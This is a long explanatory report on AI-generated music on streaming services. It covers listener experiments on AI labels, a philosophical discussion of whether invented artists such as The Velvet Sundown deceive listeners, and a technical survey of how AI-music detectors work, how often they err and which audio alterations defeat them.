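Exposing an act usually changes several things at once, including its publicity and which playlists carry it. Experiments can isolate the effect of the information by playing people the same music and telling them different things about who made it.

Stammer and colleagues, from two Austrian universities, tested 178 people with 76 AI-generated instrumental pieces. They wrote 38 descriptions, such as "a joyful, bouncy, animated trance song", and gave each to both Suno and Stable Audio. Each participant heard 18 excerpts of about a minute, twice each, and rated how much they liked them.

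| What the researchers told the group | People | Average liking, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI composed the music | 56 | 2.88 |
| The music comes from movie soundtracks | 63 | 3.18 |
| People composed some pieces and AI others, and you must guess which | 59 | 2.87 |

The last group, whose music the researchers call "unlabeled", liked the music as much as the first group did. This doesn't show that an AI label makes no difference, because the researchers had given the last group a definition of AI music and asked them to look for it in every piece. Those instructions may have lowered their ratings as much as an AI label would.

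Someone who comes across an AI act on Spotify, with a human name and portrait, is closer to the soundtrack group, which had no reason to think of AI. People who knew about the AI liked the music 0.3 points less than that group did. However, the researchers acknowledge that people tend to have good associations with film music, so the "movie soundtrack" description could have raised that group's ratings. A group that heard the pieces with no description would have shown how much of the gap came from AI's bad reputation and how much from film music's good one.

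The size of the effect is uncertain as well. After the researchers adjusted for participants' personalities, musical habits and attitudes to AI, the soundtrack group's advantage shrank to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that people's general attitude to AI matters more than what they are told about a particular piece. That goes a little too far, because the range of plausible values ran from −0.02 to 0.43, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than the original one. The researchers measured attitudes at the end of the session, so if hearing 18 pieces described as AI music changed how some people felt about AI, the adjustment would have removed part of the effect they were studying.

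The choice of generator made a bigger difference than the description. People rated Suno's pieces 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's. In the group that had to guess, people liked a piece more when they thought a person had made it, with a strong correlation of 0.78 (1 would be perfect). The correlation doesn't show that believing a person made a piece causes people to like it more, since they may assume that a good piece must be human-made.

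In open-ended comments, participants mentioned the human touch most often. Some cared about an artist's personality or the history behind a song, and others objected to AI companies training on musicians' work without consent. A few were indifferent, including one who wrote, "If it sounds good then I don't mind if it was artificially generated".

Earlier experiments disagree about whether people mark music down when they believe a machine made it. Stammer and colleagues summarize several that found no consistent penalty, including one from 2016 with string quartets by human and computer composers and one from 2021 with classical and pop pieces. Others found one:

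- Shank and colleagues (2023) found that people liked classical excerpts less when they believed AI had composed them, but found no such effect for electronic music.
- Ansani and colleagues (2024) played people identical piano performances, which they rated higher when they believed the pianist was human.
- Millet and colleagues (2023) found that people felt less awe at music they thought was by AI and considered it less creative.
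- Déguernel and colleagues (2022) found signs of a bias among people who play Irish folk music.

One explanation is that the penalty depends on the genre. Listeners may expect a human pianist or fiddler and mind when there isn't one, but accept machines in electronic music. Stammer and colleagues tested this and found no difference across 15 styles, but they had only about five pieces in each style, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The playlist music in Spotify's Perfect Fit Content program, much of it solo piano and jazz, would be an interesting case to test, because people made it but listeners don't know who.

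An experiment that Tubadji and colleagues published in 2021 comes closest to what happens when an act is exposed. Participants rated pieces, learned where each had come from, and then rated them again. Their ratings of the AI-generated music fell. Asking for a second rating immediately after the news may have suggested that they ought to change their minds, so the drop could be larger than it would be for someone listening to a playlist at home.

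Fans of an invented band have been misled, which is different from seeing a piece labeled "AI" before hearing it. In the Austrian study, participants who were told that AI had composed the music knew this from the start. The soundtrack group was misled, but they learned about the study only from a screen at the end, after rating the music, so their ratings don't show how they reacted to finding out.

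## Whether leaving out the AI is deception

When the makers of The Velvet Sundown admitted using AI, many listeners felt "betrayed" because nobody had told them what they were hearing, as Gerber recounts in *Streaming the Unseen*, a University of Richmond blog post. But people can feel betrayed when nobody has deceived them, so the accusation needs an argument. It has three premises:

1. By publishing a profile with a name, a face and a life story, an uploader tells people that such a performer exists.
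2. Listeners believe this and rely on it when they decide what to play, follow or support.
3. The uploader knows it is false and wants them to believe it.

If all of this is true, the uploader has deceived those listeners. None of the premises is about AI, so the argument applies to invented pianists whose music was recorded by real pianists as well as to invented bands whose music was AI-generated.

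### Lies, misleading impressions and silence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement made by someone who does not believe it and intends someone else to believe it. A statement requires words or a gesture with an agreed meaning, such as a nod. Someone who wears a police uniform without being a police officer may fool people but has not made a statement, and so has not lied. Likewise, an uploader who posts an AI-generated photograph of a guitarist has not lied, but adding a sentence about the guitarist's childhood would be a lie. A statement to the general public can also be a lie, as in an advertisement.

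On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Pictures and true statements can both deceive. Deception has to succeed, so an uploader who writes a false biography that nobody reads has lied without deceiving anyone.

In philosophy, a "palter" is a true statement made to mislead. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. The notice on IngaRose's Instagram account that the music was "refined using Suno" comes close to a palter if Suno produced the vocals.

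Philosophers disagree about whether silence can be deception. The traditional definition of lying excludes omissions, but Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that people can deceive by omission, for instance by not correcting a child's belief in Santa Claus. Others reply that keeping people ignorant is not deceiving them, because an ignorant person has no false belief. Joseph Ellin, quoted in the University of Arkansas' *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion.

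On Ellin's view, an uploader who deliberately says nothing about AI can deceive people today, because most streaming users believe their playlists contain no AI-generated music. If people came to assume that any unfamiliar singer might be AI-generated, the same silence would leave them uncertain but not mistaken.

| What the uploader publishes | Can it be a lie? | Can it deceive? |
|---|---|---|
| A written biography of an invented person | Yes | Yes |
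| An AI-generated portrait | No | Yes |
| A true but slanted note about the use of AI | No | Yes |
| Nothing about AI | No | Disputed, but on Ellin's view yes, if listeners wrongly conclude that people performed the music |

### The argument applied to cases

Whoever wrote the biography of Ekfat, the supposed Icelandic beat maker on Spotify's lo-fi playlists, lied in the strictest sense. The writer made specific false claims about a conservatory and a crew, and nothing on the profile marked them as a joke. But there is no evidence that AI made the music, so a fan of Ekfat was wrong about who the artist was but probably right to think that a person had composed the tracks.

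The Velvet Sundown's makers also lied by publishing a biography of four nonexistent musicians. They ended the lie in July 2025 by rewriting the biography, though the music stayed the same. Someone who hears the songs on a playlist and never opens the profile may still think the band is real, but it would be a stretch to say the makers are still deceiving that person, since the truth is on the act's own page.

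The makers also announced that the project "isn't a trick" but "a mirror", according to Berklee's explainer. This amounts to calling it fiction or art. Novelists don't lie, because they don't intend readers to take the story as fact. But on the traditional definition of lying, a novelist who wanted readers to believe an invented story was a true one in disguise would be lying. Similarly, the makers' later explanation cannot excuse the June biography if they wanted people to believe it at the time.

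Gorillaz and Hatsune Miku show that inventing a performer is not harmful in itself. The members of Gorillaz are animated characters, and Miku is a hologram with a synthetic voice that does not depend on AI, as the student magazine 34th Street points out. Fans know these performers are fictional, so the invented names, faces and life stories do not mislead them.

Milli Vanilli, a pop duo of the late 1980s, are a problem for the argument as stated. Both men existed and the public knew their real faces, but other singers had recorded the vocals. They plainly deceived their audience, yet they would pass a test based only on whether the performer exists. A better first premise would be that the uploader presents a particular person as the performer of the recording. The uploader's claim is false if that person is invented, or is real but did not sing on the recording.

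This matters for songwriters who use AI under their own names. In *Artistic Crimes* (1979), the philosopher Denis Dutton describes a musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece composed in advance. The music is the musician's own, but the audience is wrong about what it has heard. A songwriter who released a generated voice under her own name and portrait without disclosing it would be doing something similar, because listeners would take the voice for hers. The country singer Randy Travis, who lost his singing voice after a stroke, released a song in 2024 with an AI copy of his voice, and his team explained how they had made it, according to Gerber. Listeners who had heard the explanation were not deceived.

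AI-written lyrics are less likely to mislead, because listeners don't usually assume that singers write their own words. Beyoncé's "American Requiem", for example, has 15 credited writers and producers. Listeners are more likely to make that assumption about a singer-songwriter who presents the songs as a diary.

In the reverse case, a human lyricist writes for an invented singer, as Telisha Jones does for Xania Monet. Listeners who are moved by the words and believe a person wrote them are correct, but they are mistaken if they think the voice and face are also a real person's. Jones's openness about her method is good evidence that she does not intend to deceive, though the portrait can still mislead people.

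### Who the artist is and how the music was made

The cases involve two kinds of false belief, and correcting one does not correct the other.

| Case | Wrong about who the artist is? | Wrong about how the recording was made? |
|---|---|---|
| Ekfat | Yes | Probably not |
| The Velvet Sundown, before the new biography | Yes | Yes |
| The Velvet Sundown, after it | Only if they haven't read it | Only if they haven't read it |
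| Gorillaz and Hatsune Miku | No | No |
| Milli Vanilli | No | Yes, about who sang |
| Songwriter who silently releases a generated voice as her own | No | Yes |
| Human lyricist behind an invented singer | Yes | Yes, about the voice but not the words |

PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid-September* (2026) notes that public debate tends to merge two questions, whether the artist is a real person and whether the music was made with AI. Spotify separates them and says its "AI Persona" badge is "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made". Spotify's *AI Persona Badging* defines such a persona as a photorealistic identity created with AI "in a way that could lead you to believe they're a real person".

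The definition is close to the idea of a misleading impression and does not require intent to deceive, but it leaves out several of the cases above. A ghost artist with no portrait, or with a stock photograph of a real model, is not an AI Persona, and neither is a real person who claims a generated voice as their own. PPC Land also lists cases that Spotify has not settled, such as a real performer with a synthetic portrait or a fictional singer whose vocals a person recorded.

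### Objections and replies

Spotify's usual defense is that musicians have always used invented names. Ben Camp, who teaches songwriting at Berklee, calls AI only the newest tool in a long tradition of ghost artists and points to Daft Punk's helmets and MF DOOM's mask. But a helmet, mask or pseudonym hides which person made the music, and fans are still right to think that someone did. Dutton similarly argues that if Shelley turned out to have written certain decent stanzas attributed to Keats, readers would not have to rethink them much.

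This is a fairly good defense of Johan Röhr's 656 artist names, though a listener might wrongly think that dozens of pianists had contributed to a playlist. It does not cover an invented life story or a singer who does not exist. Hiding performers is an old practice, but its age does not make it honest. Camp's own examples include Martha Wash, who sang "Everybody Dance Now" while C+C Music Factory kept her from the public.

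Another objection is that people who play music in the background don't rely on the artist's profile. McCarthy (2017), in *Spotify's 'fake artists' are the inevitable consequence of treating music like wallpaper*, blames fake artists on this way of listening, and Spotify's managers told staff that such listeners wouldn't know the difference. The objection is correct about someone who falls asleep to piano music and never thinks about the pianist, because that person has no false belief about the pianist and so hasn't been deceived.

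Other people do look up the artist, and uploaders write biographies for them. A supplier who was sure that nobody cared would have had no reason to invent a conservatory education for Ekfat. In the experiment by Stammer and colleagues, some participants wrote that an artist's personality and the history behind a song influenced their judgment. For people like them, a false biography distorts how they experience the music. So the objection implies that fewer people are deceived, perhaps far fewer on sleep playlists, but it does not excuse the lie.

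Some philosophers would say that only the sound matters. Dutton attributes this view to Alfred Lessing and Arthur Koestler, who were writing about forged art. They asked why a museum should remove an admired painting that turns out to be a fake, if it looks the same as before. In the 1930s, Han van Meegeren painted a fake that one expert called Vermeer's finest work. By their reasoning, a good song does not get worse when its singer turns out to be software.

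Dutton answers with an imagined recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. A listener admires the pianist's speed, then learns that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. Dutton argues that the listener is right to be disappointed, because a work of art is partly a performance, something a person achieved within certain limits. A forgery is wrong because it misrepresents that achievement. The engineers' achievement is a different one, and listeners cannot judge it until they know what it was. Dutton also accepts that expectations change, and that people would praise the engineers if speeding up recordings became normal.

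For music generators, this account makes the uploader's actions important. In *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, Cross discusses Jason Allen, who won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with a picture from the image generator Midjourney. Allen spent hours refining the prompt and then edited the result. He signed the work "Jason M Allen via Midjourney". The judges had not realized that he used AI, but said they would have given him the prize anyway. Cross therefore considers it debatable whether Allen meant to mislead them. The Velvet Sundown's makers are harder to excuse, since they credited four invented musicians.

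In *Just Fake! Why Generative AI Art is a Myth* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn compares prompting to commissioning a picture. She argues that a work of art needs an author who can take responsibility for it, which AI cannot do. Someone who writes the lyrics, picks one version out of fifty and replaces the weak passages has done more than commission a song, but still has not sung it.

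Irvin (2007) thinks Dutton gives achievement too much weight. In *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, she imagines a painter with failing eyesight who had to work through a small magnifying glass. The painter's persistence is admirable, but the obstacle doesn't make the painting better. If difficulty doesn't improve a work, it is hard to see why ease should make one worse, so a good melody may be just as good if it took a minute to make.

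Irvin argues that forgery does wider damage than Dutton allows, because people learn what a style or period is like from the examples they encounter. The hollow-eyed faces in Van Meegeren's forgeries drew more on photographs of 1930s celebrities than on Vermeer, and they distorted experts' idea of Vermeer until he confessed. People who heard Velvet Sundown songs among real ones on a Vietnam War playlist may have learned something false about the music of that period. One band among hundreds does little harm of this kind, but thousands of imitations could do much more.

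However, even if only the sound matters to how good a song is, the artist's profile can still be dishonest. A seller who passes off ordinary eggs as free-range deceives customers even if nobody can taste the difference. Hyde (2025), in *Forging artistic value*, argues that forgeries can have artistic value, partly because of how accurately they represent what they imitate. But listeners can admire The Velvet Sundown as a skillful imitation of 1970s rock only if they know it is an imitation.

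The last objection is that no clear line separates AI-assisted from AI-generated music. Camp knows musicians who hum a riff, have AI build an arrangement around it and then add their own instruments, and he asks whether the result is AI music or human music. There may be no good answer. Philippe Pasquier, who researches creative AI, told DW that listeners' reactions also depend on what the AI was used for.

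Some cases are clear even though the categories are blurry. The makers of The Velvet Sundown, for example, knew that Gabe Farrow did not exist. An uploader can also be honest without choosing a category, since "I wrote the words and Suno sang them" is accurate wherever the line is drawn. The blurriness matters mainly for rules that treat the two kinds of music differently, such as Tidal's royalty policy.

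### Who knew what

Uploaders of AI acts know how they made the music and usually control the profile, so they bear most of the blame. Their intentions can vary, though. A hobbyist who adds a generated portrait because the page looks empty may not have thought about what listeners will conclude, whereas someone who invents a quotation from *Billboard* clearly wants people to believe it. Uploaders who have bots play their tracks mostly deceive the services and royalty collectors, since hardly anyone listens to their songs.

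Production companies such as Firefly know that real musicians made their recordings and that the named artists do not exist. They can be blamed for hiding the people who did the work, and for false biographies if they wrote or approved them. An ambient musician who recorded for one of Spotify's suppliers told Harper's that there was "a layer of smoke screen" and that nobody wanted the music to be traceable. The musicians often knew little about what happened to their recordings. A jazz player in the same article said he submitted tracks and was "not really sure what happens from there".

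Distributors do not normally know whether the performer exists, so they rarely deceive anyone. They can still be careless, for example by accepting thousands of tracks under hundreds of names from one customer without asking who performed them.

Spotify's responsibility differs between the two kinds of ghost artist. Its defense over The Velvet Sundown was that third parties create, own and upload all the tracks, and no evidence has emerged that its staff knew about the band before the public did. In the Perfect Fit Content program, staff knew that the company was promoting cheaper music from particular suppliers, and a former editor told Harper's that employees worried it wasn't being transparent with users about where the music came from. Spotify's silence was not a lie, but it may have been deception, depending on how much the staff knew about the invented performers, which Harper's does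 not establish for Ekfat.

Spotify's old "Verified Artist" mark, which ghost artists often had, is a better example of a misleading impression. Spotify used it accurately to mean that someone had claimed the profile, but listeners could easily think that Spotify had checked that the artist was real. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional acts. On that usage, the mark misled listeners but Spotify did not deceive them, because there is no evidence that it intended the misunderstanding.

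It became harder for Spotify to plead ignorance after the Velvet Sundown affair. In August 2025 it told NPR that it "doesn't police the tools artists use", according to GBH. That is a reasonable position on tools, but it doesn't address the invention of four band members. Hot Press' *Spotify announces new policies embracing AI use in music* (2025) reported that the policies Spotify announced that September let accounts like The Velvet Sundown continue while encouraging them to disclose AI. A year later, Spotify acknowledged that listeners don't like discovering that a seemingly human artist is AI-generated, so it can hardly argue that a missing notice makes no difference to them.

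### Wrongs to listeners and wrongs to musicians

Deceived listeners lose very little money, because a subscription costs the same whatever they play, but they do lose the chance to choose for themselves. Some would have played the song anyway, some would have skipped it, and a few had become attached to a person who does not exist. Telling listeners that a song is AI-made prevents this wrong entirely, however it affects the song's popularity.

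Musicians lose income when another act takes their plays or playlist slots, whether or not anyone is deceived. Irvin illustrates Dutton's view of forgery with an athlete who secretly takes performance-enhancing drugs. If the rules openly allowed the drugs, nobody would be cheating, but athletes who did not take them would still lose. Similarly, an AI act that discloses everything is paid from the royalty pool by the same formula as one that hides its use of AI.

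Secrecy adds somewhat to the musicians' loss. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 43 percent of streaming users said they would skip AI-generated music without listening. If they all did, secrecy would account for about 430,000 of every million plays of an undisclosed AI act, worth roughly $1,300 to $2,150. People probably skip less than they claim, so the real figure is likely lower. Disclosure would recover even less for musicians displaced by Perfect Fit Content, because Spotify's editors chose that music and many of its listeners weren't paying attention to the artist.

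Performers whose names are hidden, like the ambient musician, can also complain that they get no credit for their work. A generated singer isn't a person who could be denied credit, though the musicians whose recordings trained the generator may have a complaint of their own.

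## How software detects AI-generated music

If an uploader doesn't disclose AI use, a streaming service can still look for it in the recording. Listeners are unreliable at recognizing AI-generated music, but music generators leave traces that software can measure even when nobody can hear them. The software cannot expose Johan Röhr's 656 artist names, because it examines the sound, not the artist's profile, and a human composed that music.

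### Where the traces come from

In most music generators, one part of the model composes the song in a compressed form, with far fewer numbers per second than a recording, and another part, the decoder, expands those numbers into sound. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by researchers at Deezer, shows mathematically that this expansion leaves regular peaks in the frequency spectrum, which measures how much energy a sound has at each frequency.

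A decoder layer that multiplies the number of values by eight works roughly like this:

1. It inserts seven zeros after each value, so that 1,000 values a second become 8,000.
2. Inserting the zeros repeats the spectrum of the original values at higher frequencies.
3. That spectrum usually has a strong peak at zero, because the values do not average out to zero. The repeats put copies of the peak at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz (cycles per second).
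4. The layer then applies a short filter, which has too few adjustable numbers to remove all the peaks except in special cases.

Decoders have several such layers, and each one copies the peaks from the layer before. The total is

number of peaks = (*k*₁ × *k*₂ × … × *k*ₙ) ÷ 2 + 1, rounded down,

where each *k* is the factor by which a layer multiplies the number of values. EnCodec, a decoder that the open-source generator MusicGen uses, has factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which gives 161 peaks. In its 48,000-hertz version they are 150 hertz apart.

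The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on its training music. The researchers trained a decoder called DAC four times, twice on the same music with different random starting values and once on each of two other collections. The peaks appeared in the same places every time. Better training data would therefore not remove them, but redesigning the decoder may move them.

The researchers found the peaks by averaging the spectrum over a whole track, which blurs the changing notes together but leaves the peaks at the same frequencies. They then subtracted the smooth background and trained a simple statistical model on what remained. The model caught every song from the two generator versions it was trained on, Suno 3.5 and Udio 130, and wrongly flagged only 0.03 percent of human-made tracks. It also caught at least 99.9 percent of songs from two older Suno versions, but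 only 40 percent from Udio 32, which the researchers suspect had a different decoder.

### What the software learns to recognize

A simple way to train a detector is to give software AI-generated and human-made songs and let it learn the difference. But if most of the human music is classical and most of the AI music is rap, the software may only learn to recognize classical music.

An earlier Deezer study, *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), avoided this by running 25,000 human-made tracks through nine decoder settings. Each copy had the same notes, words and file quality as the original, so the two differed only in the traces left by the decoder. The detector reached 99.8 percent accuracy. It also caught 99.9 percent of excerpts from MusicGen, although it had never trained on a generated song.

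In this training data, a human performance counts as "synthetic" once it has passed through a decoder. So the software detects how the sound was produced, not who wrote or played the music. It could falsely flag a real performance that a musician ran through a similar AI compression tool, and it would miss an AI-written melody played on a real piano.

### Comparing two descriptions of the same song

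A second family of detectors analyzes the musical content. *Melody or Machine* (Batra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes one called CLAM, built from two existing models, one trained on music and the other on speech. Each model turns the full mix into a list of numbers. The music model's list mostly reflects harmony and rhythm, and the speech model's reflects the texture of the voice and other sounds.

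During training, CLAM learns from human-made songs that the two lists for one song should be close together and that lists from different songs should be further apart:

distance(music list of song A, voice list of song A) + margin < distance(music list of song A, voice list of song B)

The model also learns to separate human-made from AI-generated songs. The researchers hypothesize that generators do not fully reproduce how voice and accompaniment fit together in a real recording. For example, a human singer's tone changes with pitch.

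The researchers tested CLAM on 130,435 songs, about half of them human-made. The AI-generated songs came from generators or versions that were not in the training data. CLAM scored 0.925 on F1, a measure that combines the share of AI songs caught with the share of flags that are correct (1 is perfect). The best competing detector scored 0.896. Without the matching rule, CLAM's score fell to 0.875, so the rule helps, but this doesn't prove the researchers' hypothesis, because both models analyze the whole mix without isolating the singer.

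Other researchers have built detectors that transcribe a song's lyrics and look for signs of AI writing. Lyrics alone would be a poor guide to ghost artists. Telisha Jones writes Xania Monet's lyrics, so a detector should classify them as human, but it could flag a human singer performing lyrics written by a chatbot.

In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) report finding further clues that a musician could check by ear or from a transcription: chord changes that don't suit the style, piano passages with more than ten notes at once, wind parts that leave no time to breathe, and syllables that aren't words. These clues are easier to explain to an accused artist than a statistical score, but the paper gives only examples and doesn't report how often each clue occurs. Some of these clues also appear in human recordings, for instance when someone records two piano parts on top of each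 other.

### Benchmark results

Detectors often score above 99 percent, but results from different papers are hard to compare. *ArtifactBench* (2026) points out that the papers use different training music and excerpt lengths and combine scores differently, so a higher score may reflect an easier test.

Liu and colleagues tested 11 detectors on the same collection of 361,166 tracks, which includes music from ten generators. They trained nine of the detectors themselves, including their own version of Deezer's published peak-finding method. The table shows four of these. AST and ResNet18 are neural networks that analyze a picture of the spectrum over time, and M5 works directly on the sound wave.

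| | AST | ResNet18 | M5 | Deezer's published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on music like the training data | over 99% | over 99% | 94.3% | 97.6% |
| Human-made tracks from another collection, correctly passed | 79.8% | under 60% | 75.8% | 94.4% |
| AI tracks missed after MP3 compression | 24.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% | 12.3% |
| AI tracks missed after a change of pitch or timing | 4.2% | 11.3% | 26.2% | 93.6% |
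| AI remixes of human music missed | 4.8% | 0.0% | 20.1% | 36.8% |

The second row is the most worrying for musicians. Its tracks were uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, long before song generators existed, yet six of the nine detectors flagged more than 40 percent of them as AI-generated. These detectors had probably learned what the human-made music in their training collections sounded like and treated anything else as AI, the problem that Afchar and colleagues tried to avoid.

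Liu and colleagues also tested two commercial services. Ircam Amplify missed 29 percent of AI-generated tracks, but 98.6 percent of its flags were correct. Resemble AI, better known for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 71 percent of human-made tracks.

Most detectors are less accurate on songs from generators they weren't trained on. SpecTTTra, a well-known neural network, scored 0.97 on a large test set of Suno and Udio songs, but Batra and colleagues found that it scored only 0.51 to 0.69 on songs from sources outside its training data. Liu and colleagues got better results when they left one generator at a time out of the training data, with several networks often scoring above 95 percent. However, some of their generators share training data, so the one left out may still have resembled the others.

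### Altered recordings

Afchar and colleagues tested their detector on altered AI tracks. Adjusting the bass and treble or adding echo made little difference. Changing the pitch reduced detection much more, and the detector then caught only 1 to 3 percent of tracks from two of the four types of decoder. Strong file compression and added noise also caused large drops. The detector still classified human-made tracks correctly more than 99 percent of the time, so alterations mostly cause it to miss AI tracks rather than flag human ones. It seems to label music as human unless it finds a trace of AI generation.

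Re-recording a song from a loudspeaker adds echo, noise and usually another round of compression, so the noise and compression would probably do the most damage. Broadcast audio is also difficult. Detectors' F1 scores fall below 0.60 on it, partly because the music is often short and mixed with speech, according to Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*

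Changing a song's speed defeats peak-finding methods. Playing it 10 percent faster raises every frequency by 10 percent, so a peak at 8,000 hertz moves to 8,800, where the detector doesn't check. Uploaders may do this without trying to evade detection, since sped-up songs are popular on TikTok.

*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), which has two Deezer co-authors, offers a partial fix. On a logarithmic frequency scale, a speed change shifts all the peaks by the same distance. The paper's detector slides the expected pattern along the scale until it finds the best match, which also shows how much faster or slower the track is. On speed-altered songs from Suno 5, its F1 score was 0.986, compared with 0.675 for the older method trained on the same altered music. When the pitch was changed without the speed, its F1 fell to 0.279. However,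 it still scored most AI songs higher than human-made ones, so a lower threshold might detect many of them.

The new detector must still be trained to recognize each generator's pattern, though training takes less than five minutes. Afchar and colleagues found that extra training on altered tracks or a new decoder reliably restored their detector's accuracy. They compare this upkeep to the regular updates antivirus software needs because attackers keep changing their methods.

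### Why AI-assisted tracks are the hard case

A band that records its own guitar and drums and adds an AI-generated singer produces a track with traces in only one part. The other instruments can cover them. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues measured this with 240 professionally recorded songs for which they had each instrument's recording separately. They passed some of the parts through EnCodec, mixed them with the untouched parts, and calculated

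AI share = energy of the AI parts ÷ energy of all parts

for 21,212 mixes. Their detector was over 99 percent accurate on tracks that were entirely one kind or the other. On mixes where the AI share was below half, its typical score was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). The score approached 1 only when the AI share was above 90 percent. So a score of 0.05 doesn't mean that a track is 5 percent AI. It could be 40 percent.

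Detection also depended on the instrument. Drums and guitar carried strong traces, while vocals were hard to detect and bass was nearly impossible. When the researchers retrained the software to estimate the AI share directly, it was off by about 8 percentage points on average.

These AI parts were human performances passed through a single decoder. They were not the output of Suno or Udio, whose traces may lie at other frequencies. The researchers also left out the editing that a producer would normally do. Real mixes might therefore be easier or harder to judge.

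Detecting AI music is difficult partly because researchers must decide what counts as AI music. *The AI music arms race* (2025) argues that they need to think carefully about this definition. A song with a quiet AI-generated voice over a loud human band is mostly human when measured by sound energy, but many people would call it an AI song.

### How often a flag is wrong

Deezer says its detector is 99.8 percent accurate. It says the tool may miss about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. At those rates, if 90,000 tracks of each kind arrived every day, the tool would miss about 180 and wrongly flag fewer than 9 a day. Over a year, it would miss about 65,700 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 3,300 human-made ones.

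Deezer does not describe the test behind these figures. They are plausible for unaltered songs from generators the company knows, but published research suggests misses would be far more common for altered or AI-assisted tracks. Liu and colleagues found a 5.6 percent false alarm rate for Deezer's published method, which shows how much the rate can depend on the music. They did not test the company's current tool, so the figure is not a fair measure of it.

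Deezer says it reduces errors further by tagging albums instead of single tracks. That makes sense if the software has to find traces of AI on several tracks before it tags an album. If one flagged track were enough, up to about 1 in 1,000 human-made albums with ten tracks would wrongly be tagged. Deezer doesn't say which rule it uses.

Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem when AI-generated tracks are rare. Let *p* be the share of tracks that are AI-generated, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human-made tracks it wrongly flags. Then

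share of flags that are wrong = *f* × (1 − *p*) ÷ [*f* × (1 − *p*) + *d* × *p*]

Suppose a catalog has a million tracks, 1 percent of them AI-generated, and the detector catches 99.8 percent of those:

| False alarm rate | AI tracks flagged | Human-made tracks flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,980 | 99 | 1% |
| 1% | 9,980 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 5.6% | 9,980 | 55,440 | 85% |

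If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human-made tracks, about half of all the tracks it flags would therefore be human-made. A 1 percent false alarm rate is not unusually high, since Ircam Amplify's results work out to about 2 percent.

The same detector's flags are much more reliable on new uploads to Deezer, about half of which are AI-generated. It would wrongly flag 900 of 90,000 human-made tracks and correctly flag 89,820 AI-generated ones, so only 1 percent of its flags would be wrong. A service should therefore be more cautious about flags on its old catalog than about flags on new uploads. Old recordings are also useful for testing detectors, because almost any flag on a song from before generators existed is a mistake.

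Dugelay and colleagues warn that a false accusation can do irreparable harm to a musician's income and reputation. They recommend using detection scores as one signal alongside human review. Peak-finding methods make that review easier because the reviewer can see the peaks that led the software to flag a track.

### Marks attached at creation

Detection would be easier if generators marked their own output. In a study for the European Commission, Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, compare several ways to do this:

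| Method | What the generator company must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance record, a note in the file about how it was made | Sign each file with a secret key and publish a matching key for checking | Anyone can strip the record from the file |
| Watermark, a hidden signal in the sound itself | Add it to every song and give services software that reads it | Editing or compression can damage it |
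| Fingerprint database, a store of short descriptions of known recordings | Record every song it generates and let services search the database | It cannot recognize songs that are not in it |

C2PA is an open standard for signed records of a file's origin. A valid signature is nearly impossible to forge, so it is much stronger evidence than a detector's score. However, the record has to stay attached to the file as it passes from the generator through the uploader and distributor to the streaming service, and an uploader who wants to hide the use of AI has a strong motive to remove it.

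A watermark is harder to remove than metadata because it is part of the sound. Making it stronger helps it survive compression but can make it audible, which matters more in music than in most other uses. Google, Meta, Sony and others have developed watermarks based on neural networks, but there is no common standard, so a service would need a separate reader for each company's watermark.

Unlike a detector's score, a mark can also carry details such as which program produced the sound, and in principle it could record which part of a song is AI-generated. The lack of a mark doesn't show whether a song is AI-generated, because most human-made music has none and someone running an open-source generator could switch the marking off. Serra and colleagues conclude that no single method is good enough and recommend combining signed records and watermarks with software that looks for traces of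 AI generation in unmarked music.

Afchar and colleagues, who built a detector, suggest that regulating the big technology companies might be more efficient than trying to catch AI songs afterwards. They mention watermarking as one option, which would stop most casual users, but not determined ones, from passing off generated songs as human-made.

### Why Spotify combines several signals

Spotify said in its October 2026 statement, quoted by Stereogum, that it combines detection tools with other signals because AI detection "has limitations, and it will only get harder as generative AI evolves", and because no single signal catches all spam or slop.

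Acting only when two different checks agree can greatly reduce the share of wrong flags. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the 10,000 AI-generated tracks in the million-track catalog and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human-made ones. About 52 percent of its flags are wrong. If a check on upload patterns has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, both will flag 8,100 AI-generated tracks and 99 human-made ones, so only about 1 percent of the shared flags are wrong. But 1,900 AI-generated tracks get through instead of 1,000.

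In practice the mistakes may be related. A human producer who releases hundreds of heavily processed ambient tracks could set off both checks.

The combination is also better at finding spam than hidden AI. The Velvet Sundown released two albums in fifteen days, which is fast for a rock band but far less music than the thousands of tracks Michael Smith uploaded, and many of its listeners were probably real. Upload patterns and listener feedback might not have raised suspicion about the band, but Deezer's software flagged its music based on the sound.

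## How streaming services label AI-generated music

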